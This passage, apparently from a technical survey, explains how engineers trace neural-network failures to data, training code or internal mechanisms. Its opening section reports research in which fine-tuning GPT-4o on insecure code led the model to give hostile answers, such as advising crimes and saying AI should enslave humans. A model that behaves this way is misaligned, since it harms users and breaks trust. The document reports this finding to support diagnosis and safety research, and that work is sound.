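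In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset consisted of 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including advice to commit crimes and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

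The flawed code alone does not explain this. When Betley and colleagues kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the model did not develop the wider problem. They also could not avoid the problem by stopping the training early, because in a smaller model harmful answers kept becoming more likely while the coding skill was still improving.

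An investigator who saw only the finished model would have little reason to suspect that a set of programming exercises caused the failure. Even researchers who know the cause disagree about how it had this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each explanation rests on a different combination of data and models, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. One explanation, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minegishi and colleagues, is that features overlap in the network (superposition), so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it.

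"Everything" is an exaggeration, because the fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Harmful answers were more common when a question's format resembled that of the training data, so the spread follows some pattern that a better theory might predict. Until then, an engineer who changes a network's data cannot focus retesting on a few dependent parts, as traceability links allow in conventional software.

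### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds produces different weights. The resulting networks may score equally well on the test data, which normally resemble the training data, but behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such networks. The three repairs to the battery neuron are a small example, since they give the same output at (1,1) but different outputs at (2,0).

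D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies typically gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs, but on 51% of a set showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

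A medical system that examines retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease had the same problem. Ten versions differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Accuracy varied more among them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

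Diagnosing a failure includes working out whether it comes from the data or from a single training run. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the labels in the training data, so any network trained to do well on those data would tend to use them. Retraining with a different random seed would not help, and the data need correcting. In an underspecified case, by contrast, the data allow both good and bad solutions, and chance determines which one a run produces.

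This weakens a simple version of the counterfactual test. Suppose the battery supplier adds photographs of torn batteries and retrains, and the failure disappears. The photographs may have fixed it, but a new random seed alone might have done the same. To find out, the supplier has to train several networks with the new photographs and several without, then compare the two groups. For a large model, even one extra run may cost too much.

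Larger networks may vary less. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a bigger image network whose copies all started from the same earlier training on 300 million pictures. The standard deviation on pixelated images fell to 0.8 points, still far larger than on the ordinary test. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained with different seeds. As training went on, the models first became more alike and then drifted apart, and only the larger ones later grew more alike again. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so differences may persist in the unusual cases where failures tend to occur.

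Better tools cannot remove this obstacle entirely. When several networks fit the data equally well, the data do not determine which one training will produce. Engineers can narrow the choice by adding requirements and testing for them, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this does not have to lower the ordinary test score. But someone first has to specify what the network should do in conditions the ordinary test does not cover.

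### Tests that reach every part

Programmers use code coverage, the share of a program's code that ran during testing, to judge whether they have tested the program enough. If the branch that handles negative prices never ran, the programmer knows to add a test with a negative price. This works because the programmer wrote separate branches for different cases.

A typical network has no such branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions for a picture of a can as for a picture of a battery, only on different numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100% structural coverage. That figure is accurate, but it shows only that the arithmetic runs.

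In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed instead measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. For most of the networks they examined, a single random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Their tool searched for inputs that activated more neurons and also made several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks. For example, one self-driving network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guard rail when the photograph was slightly darker. But the tool searched for disagreement as well as coverage, so these results do not show that coverage helped find the errors.

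Later results were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that about 25 random inputs can activate nearly all the neurons in a network, and that errors still remain undiscovered. Researchers have also developed finer measures. One described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into bands and counts how many bands the tests reach.

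In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. If a measure helps to find errors, inputs that cause errors should add noticeably more coverage than inputs with random noise, but the difference was only 0.32%. Most of the measures did reflect how varied a set of tests was, which has some value. A rise in coverage seems mainly to indicate an unfamiliar input, whether or not the network handles it correctly.

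Ordinary code coverage doesn't work for neural networks, and no tool can fix this, because a network runs the same code every time. It is still unclear whether another measure could replace it. A good replacement would have to divide a network's behaviour into cases that matter to its users, and neurons that each serve several functions do not provide that division.

### Unusually open to experiment

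Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, record every internal signal and change any of them while the network runs, so these obstacles don't come from a lack of access. If an experiment goes wrong, the original is still on the disk. By contrast, Ohno's machine could not go back to its state before the shaft wore, and the Ariane investigators had to reconstruct a flight they could not rerun.

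Artificial networks compare even more favourably with brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, while researchers routinely record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of pictures. According to the review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), neuroscientists can test whether their methods give meaningful insights by trying them on artificial networks, because these are "fully observable" and "fully malleable".

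This kind of access can help researchers predict failures. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models averaged a signal over all the preceding text to track how deeply lists were nested. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, whose internal workings nobody had analyzed.

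Repeating a run exactly takes care. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, but setting the "temperature" to zero switches this off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. Computers round off as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or type of processors, or the number of requests processed together, can noticeably change a model's answers. In models that write out long chains of reasoning, a tiny difference near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

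Engineers can prevent results from varying between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, that gives identical results each time. An investigator can therefore repeat a failure if the operator ran such software and kept the exact input, weights and settings. Someone who used the model only through a commercial service usually has the input but not the weights or settings.

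There is a strong case that causes are easier to find in a trained network, because few physical systems allow so many exact experiments with so little effort. But experiments alone can't establish what the network should do, and that specification is missing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a paradox that researchers know every formal detail of a network and still struggle to predict and control what it does. The battery neuron is easy to predict, because three numbers determine every output, and the engineer can try any repair in seconds. The engineer still has to ask the plant what should happen to an empty carton.

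### What people who debug networks report

There is little evidence on how engineers handle these difficulties in practice. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports 228 replies to a recruitment survey but only four interviews completed by publication. All four interviewees were academic researchers, one of whom had also debugged networks in industry. Their answers are useful as examples but cannot show how common a problem is.

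The interviewees often traced the problem to the input data. They checked by hand whether the data had the right shape at each stage, printed intermediate values and wrote their own scripts to collect failures in a table. They used commercial tools such as Weights & Biases and Comet ML to plot and compare training runs. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools mostly support building and training networks, and often do little to help people understand why a network fails.

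One interviewee wanted a tool that would suggest a remedy, such as a lower learning rate or more data, when the error on test data rises. Others doubted that a single automatic tool could handle testing, diagnosis and repair. One of them argued that the more such a tool does, the more assumptions about the data it relies on, and the sooner one of those assumptions proves false. Another complained that tutorials explain how to build a network but not what might go wrong with it.

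The same researcher who warned about assumptions described a network that was especially poor at identifying names that sounded like they came from a particular ethnic group. The remedy was to find more datasets with many such names and retrain the network. The researcher inferred from the pattern of errors, without examining any of the network's weights, that it had seen too few examples. That diagnosis is plausible, but confirming it would require training several networks with the extra names and several without.

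## Can a failure be traced to the training data or the training process?

The direct way to confirm a diagnosis like the one about missing names is to retrain the network on different data. Retraining a large network costs too much to do often, so researchers have developed ways to predict the result without doing it. Faults in the training program need a different approach because the cause may be a single line of code.

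### Removing the data and retraining

Training-data attribution means estimating how a network's output would change if someone removed particular examples from its training data. The gold standard, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), is to remove those examples, retrain the network and compare the outputs.

Testing every example this way is rarely possible. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so removing each one in turn would take 50,000 training runs. The test would also miss any cause that several images share, because removing one of them changes almost nothing. Testing every combination within a set of only 20 images would take more than a million runs.

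Chance also affects the comparison, because two networks trained on the same data can behave differently. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore separates two questions. The first is whether networks trained without the suspected examples would fail on average, which takes many runs with different random seeds to answer. The second is whether this particular network would have failed, which an investigator can test by repeating the original run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, leaving out only the suspected ones.

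A supplier about to retrain needs the average, while someone investigating an accident usually wants to know about the network that failed. Reusing the seed may not be enough to reproduce that network. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the accuracy of identical runs with fixed seeds still differed by up to 2.9 points.

### Predicting the result with a formula

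Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that needs only the finished network. It calculates the effect of giving one training example slightly less weight, then estimates the effect of removing the example by assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the reduction in weight.

Suppose there are n training examples, and L(z) is the loss on example z. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. Now let z count slightly more, by an amount ε. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradients must cancel again:

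HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move. In directions where the loss curves steeply, z moves the weights only a little, because moving them further would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

Each example contributes 1/n of the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To get from the shift in the weights to its effect on the failed case, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on that case, z_test:

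change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the answer is negative, removing z should reduce the error, so z may have contributed to it.

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, which estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², and the average loss is lowest at θ = 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the estimate by ¼ × −6 = −1.5. The estimate actually shifts by −2, from 4 to 2, the mean of the remaining numbers.

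The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature from all four numbers. Without the 10, only three quarters of that curvature remains, so the estimate actually changes by −1.5 ÷ 0.75 = −2. The test loss adds a second error. For a test value of 2, the loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × −1.5 = −3. That would leave a loss of −1, which is impossible for a square, whereas the actual loss falls to 0.

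With more data, removing one number matters less. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift is only 0.1% too small when one number is removed, but 20% too small when 200 are removed together.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression, a simple model with a single minimum, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They took a digit that the model had misread and the 500 training images estimated to have the most influence on it. The changes predicted by the formula closely matched those from retraining.

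The formula ranks only photographs that are in the training data, so it could not reveal the root cause at the recycling plant, which was a lack of photographs of torn batteries. An investigator can use the same formula to estimate the effect of adding a photograph, but has to think of trying torn batteries first.

### Why the estimates go wrong in deep networks

In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for deep networks with the results of retraining and called the estimates "fragile" and often "erroneous". The accuracy of the estimates depended on the network's width and depth, the training settings and the choice of test case.

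Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of these errors. Most of the gap came from three differences between the formula's assumptions and real training:

- **Many minima.** A deep network has many sets of weights with equally low loss. The formula describes a small move from the current weights, while retraining from scratch may end somewhere else entirely.
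- **Damping.** In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. Engineers add a small constant to fix this, which has the same effect as penalising any large move away from the current weights.
- **Unfinished training.** Engineers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum. Retraining without an example then partly shows the effect of training for longer.

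The straight-line approximation that caused the error in the example of the mean contributed much less here, usually by at least a factor of ten. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates instead give a fairly accurate picture of how the network would change if an example were removed but the network's other predictions had to stay much the same.

This is a good defence of influence functions for some jobs, such as finding mislabelled examples. It helps less after a failure, when the question is whether the failure would have happened without the data. Doubts have also persisted, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in large language models.

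### Later methods and their scores

The Hessian is also too large to compute directly, with a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues first applied to large language models in 2023, handles each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with much smaller tables. TRAK, from the same year, compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers and can average the results over several trained networks. Datamodels don't use the Hessian. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its training subset.

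MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, starts from the loss on the failed case and works backwards through every training step, calculating how that loss would have changed if each example had counted slightly less at that step. This gives the exact influence function for that run, without assuming that training reached a minimum. It is still a straight-line prediction, so it would also estimate that removing 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 changes the mean by −1.5, when the actual change is −2.

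Researchers compare these methods using the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random share of the training data, often 1%, retrain the network and record the loss on a test case. After repeating this with hundreds of subsets, they check how well the method predicted the ranking of the losses. A score of 1 means the ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model:

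| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few long segments of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom found similar gaps. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older methods, which predict average behaviour across seeds rather than the behaviour of one particular run. But investigators often need to predict a particular run, as MAGIC does.

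MAGIC is accurate, but tracing each failure takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once. By contrast, the computation needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with the number of failures. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by tracing weighted mixtures of test cases together and then calculating the individual results. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 1% of the data removed, this method scored 0.454 using 100 passes, while the full calculation scored 0.909 using 500. The full calculation's score fell to 0.778 when 5% of the data was removed.

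MAGIC also needs a record of the training run. Developers of open models often publish only the finished weights, so outsiders can trace a failure to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training. The Gemma-2B test covered fine-tuning, as did a larger test by Quirke and colleagues on a model with seven billion weights. They traced the model's knowledge of biosecurity to individual tokens (words or parts of words), then removed the most influential 10% and retrained. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing the same number of tokens at random.

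Attribution has also helped with the failure Betley and colleagues produced, in which training on a narrow task made a model broadly harmful. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and colleagues had a second model score how harmful the answers were, then traced high scores back to the training data. Removing the data they found reduced the harmful behaviour about as much as a leading classifier of harmful text did, and sometimes more. To use such a finding, a developer has to retrain the model or attempt machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of data from a finished model.

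### Do the methods find the right examples?

A high score for random subsets does not guarantee that the top-ranked examples caused a particular failure. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small language models. They trained one model in each pair on all the text and the other on the same text without any sentence their filters had matched to a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, then checked whether three influence methods, including a version of EK-FAC, found the removed sentences.

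The results depended heavily on what was being traced. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. The share was noticeably higher in models trained on less text. For facts, the best result was 35%.

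Some of the apparent misses were probably real influences. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also helps a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

Facts were hard to trace even with the reference test. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models could apparently infer or guess many answers from other text, so those answers didn't depend on any small set of sentences.

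Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, made-up functions that each return one fixed value. The model could have learned these only from the researchers' own documents. With one document per function, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's result fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's result to almost zero.

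A low score for one of 50 equivalent documents is partly correct, since removing that document alone would change little. However, Yu and colleagues also found an avoidable cause of low scores. The methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. It makes the problem worse because its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Replacing it with −log[p/(1 − p)] removes the factor of 1 − p that shrinks the gradient. With this change, and with only the highest-scoring tokens in each document counted, the methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents. On an existing set of real facts, the new loss alone improved results in retraining tests by up to 4.9 times.

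The examples found also depend on what researchers trace. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets researchers trace any behaviour they can express as a smoothly varying number. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, tracing the ordinary loss tends to find examples about the general topic of a question, while tracing a concept inside the network leads more directly to the trait of interest.

### Faults in the training program

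Sometimes the fault is in the training program rather than the data. The program may use the wrong loss function, or a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, as when OpenAI traced a habit of its models to a reward signal. Ordinary debugging should work better on the program because people wrote it, but it often runs to the end without an error message even when it is faulty.

*Deep4ge*, the dataset of training runs with known faults, shows that the usual measurements reveal little about faults. Jahan took 59 programs that developers had posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, repaired them and inserted faults using 27 kinds of code change. Jahan ran each version 15 times and kept only the faults that clearly changed the accuracy. Jahan then tested whether two simple classifiers could tell the faulty runs from the correct ones.

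The test measures detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. One of the two classifiers, a random forest, scored 0.150 using only the measurements from the end of training and 0.227, still a poor score, using the whole training history. It scored higher, 0.401, at naming the type of fault in runs already known to be faulty, but it never correctly identified a faulty activation function, the function that a layer applies to its sums. Jahan did not tune the classifiers, so better ones may exist.

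The dataset does not include transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for transformers that measures each component separately. On a balanced scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 to 0.91 for detecting inserted faults and about 0.86 for naming their causes. It did worse on 11 real faults from public software projects, detecting 8 and naming the correct cause of only 4.

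One of those four was a fault in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. A function merged three sets of weights into one to save time. The fine-tuning code kept updating the original three, which the model no longer used, so training appeared to work but had no effect. The tool detected that the weights in use were barely changing.

Even a partly wrong diagnosis may help. In a study with 21 participants, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when people saw a diagnostic tool's output. In three of the four test cases, the tool had found the right component but named the wrong cause within it.

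### Tracing failed large training runs

Large training runs use hundreds of processors and software from many teams. Wen and colleagues cite one company's records, in which serious training failures took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. Their system, Plumbline, which Amazon uses, compares each part of a run with a trusted reference. For example, it checks that the program prepares text the same way as the model's official release, and that an interrupted run resumes from exactly the same state.

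In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems while testing five models on three training programs. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error and the loss fell as usual. In one case, a training program swapped the rows and columns of certain weight tables while loading OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The tables were square, so checking their shape could not detect the swap. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell. In another case, GLM-5.3-Flash never learned to end its replies because training skipped the token that marks the end of a reply.

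When a check fails, a coding agent narrows the search from the whole run to one processor, then one component, then one line of code. At each stage it chooses the test that takes the least work and could rule out its current explanation. One run on eight machines stopped because a processor had requested more than twice its free memory. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then found a step in the code whose memory use grew with the square of the text's length. A formula based on that step exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the records.

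To confirm a cause or a fix, the agent reruns the failed job with one change, and a human reviewer checks the finding. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the failure to a line of code. Nobody knows how many problems the checks missed, so this figure does not show how often Plumbline would succeed on an arbitrary failure. Still, these diagnoses are far more precise than any result for training data.

This precision depends on having a reference. An engineer can calculate how one training step should change the weights, even though nobody can say what the finished weights should be. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the five models, had no independent implementation in the versions Wen and colleagues tested, so Plumbline could not be used to check whether its layers worked correctly.

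## Can a failure be traced to a mechanism inside the network?

Even a complete record of training does not show which internal signals produced a particular wrong answer. At the recycling plant, the investigator's colleague found a signal that responded to shiny cylinders and weakened it to see whether the label changed. Researchers have turned this kind of experiment into a systematic search for such signals, mostly in language models.

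### Restoring one signal at a time

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Activation patching means replacing one of these internal signals with the matching signal from another run and seeing how the output changes.

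*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. It requires running the model three times. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. **Clean run.** The model receives the prompt as written and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save every internal signal.
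2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one saved signal, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The result is the share of the lost probability that returns:

share restored = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

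If restoring one signal raised the probability to 0.462, the share would be 0.461 / 0.922, or half. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can be recovered. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in this example, which makes the map less precise.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single signal in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

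An investigator can study a failure by using the prompt the model failed on for the corrupted run and a similar prompt that it answers correctly for the clean run.

### What a restored answer shows

Restoring a clean signal in a corrupted run tests whether that signal is enough to bring the answer back. Putting a corrupted signal into a clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes how these tests can give different results. If either of two pathways can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other acts as a backup. If the model needs both pathways, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not help. An investigator who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss a real cause, as can someone who removes only one of two defects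 that would each cause the failure alone.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different kinds of corruption can also lead to different conclusions about the same model, and gives tentative evidence that some kinds make the model behave abnormally. It recommends replacing the key words with similar ones, such as one landmark with another, instead of adding noise.

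Measuring the result as a probability can hide a contribution. Suppose two signals each multiply the odds of "Seattle" by 33. Starting from 0.1%, restoring the first raises the probability to about 3%, and then restoring the second raises it to about 52%. The second looks far more important, although the two contribute equally. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a measure based on the scores the model computes before turning them into probabilities.

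### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one table of weights in an MLP, W, as a store of facts. A pattern of activity k, which represents the subject, serves as the key, and multiplying it by W gives a value that carries facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first averages the activity for "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings to get k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the table:

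new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the new table by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. C summarises the activity patterns in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other stored facts. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Meng and colleagues took such results as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

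If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit, yet edits inside that range still worked. In layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

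ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, and they repeated the tests with other editing methods. Across these tests the layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

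They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to a running total. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still regard causal tracing as a sound way to find which signals carry information during a run, though where to intervene is a separate question. This defence of tracing as diagnosis is reasonable, but it means that a successful edit no longer confirms the diagnosis. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) supports this with an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model.

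*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts do not produce the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. It also finds that ROME changes a link between particular words more than it changes knowledge. The edited models did poorly on tests that reversed the fact or used a synonym.

A more hopeful reply is that causal tracing is too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) picks out individual neurons instead of layers. Its edits worked better than those of earlier locate-then-edit methods, including on questions whose answers should follow from the changed fact, though the edited models wrote somewhat less fluent text. Finer tracing may well help editing, but Wang and Veitch's result means that better edits alone cannot establish that the method found the right neurons. An engineer can use a trace to form a hypothesis about a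 failure, but has to test separately where to make the repair and what else the repair changes.

### Replacing neurons with readable features

Causal tracing identifies a place in the network but not what the signal there represents. Examining individual neurons seldom reveals this, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate these meanings. It represents a list of neuron outputs using a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the list from them. Training penalises using many entries at once, so each entry, called a feature, often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a place or a topic. People or other models label a feature from the text that activates it.

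*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) follows a computation from one feature to the next using a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the signals at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that researchers can study in place of the original. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which lines show how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the final answer. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graph takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

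A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so researchers test it by changing features in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the new answer was predictable from the graph alone.

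Predictions are sometimes less exact. When a model added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have made the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

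### How much the graphs explain

Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer test model, and the largest chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They used only text on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

Researchers score individual graphs in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only the influence that travels from prompt to answer without passing through any error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which describes a newer transcoder, reports averages of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts. These figures are a poor measure of progress because they come from different prompts and transcoders.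 In both cases, though, more than a third of the influence passed through error nodes, which are the unexplained parts of the graph.

The scores also do not show whether the original model works the way the graph suggests. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the error-corrected model behind each graph. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the company Goodfire recovered much of a known mechanism but found hints that the transcoder may break it down differently from the original model.

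Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show why the model chose it, because that step depended on attention. A July 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, added a way to break down attention. Another prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis because failures often involve unusual input.

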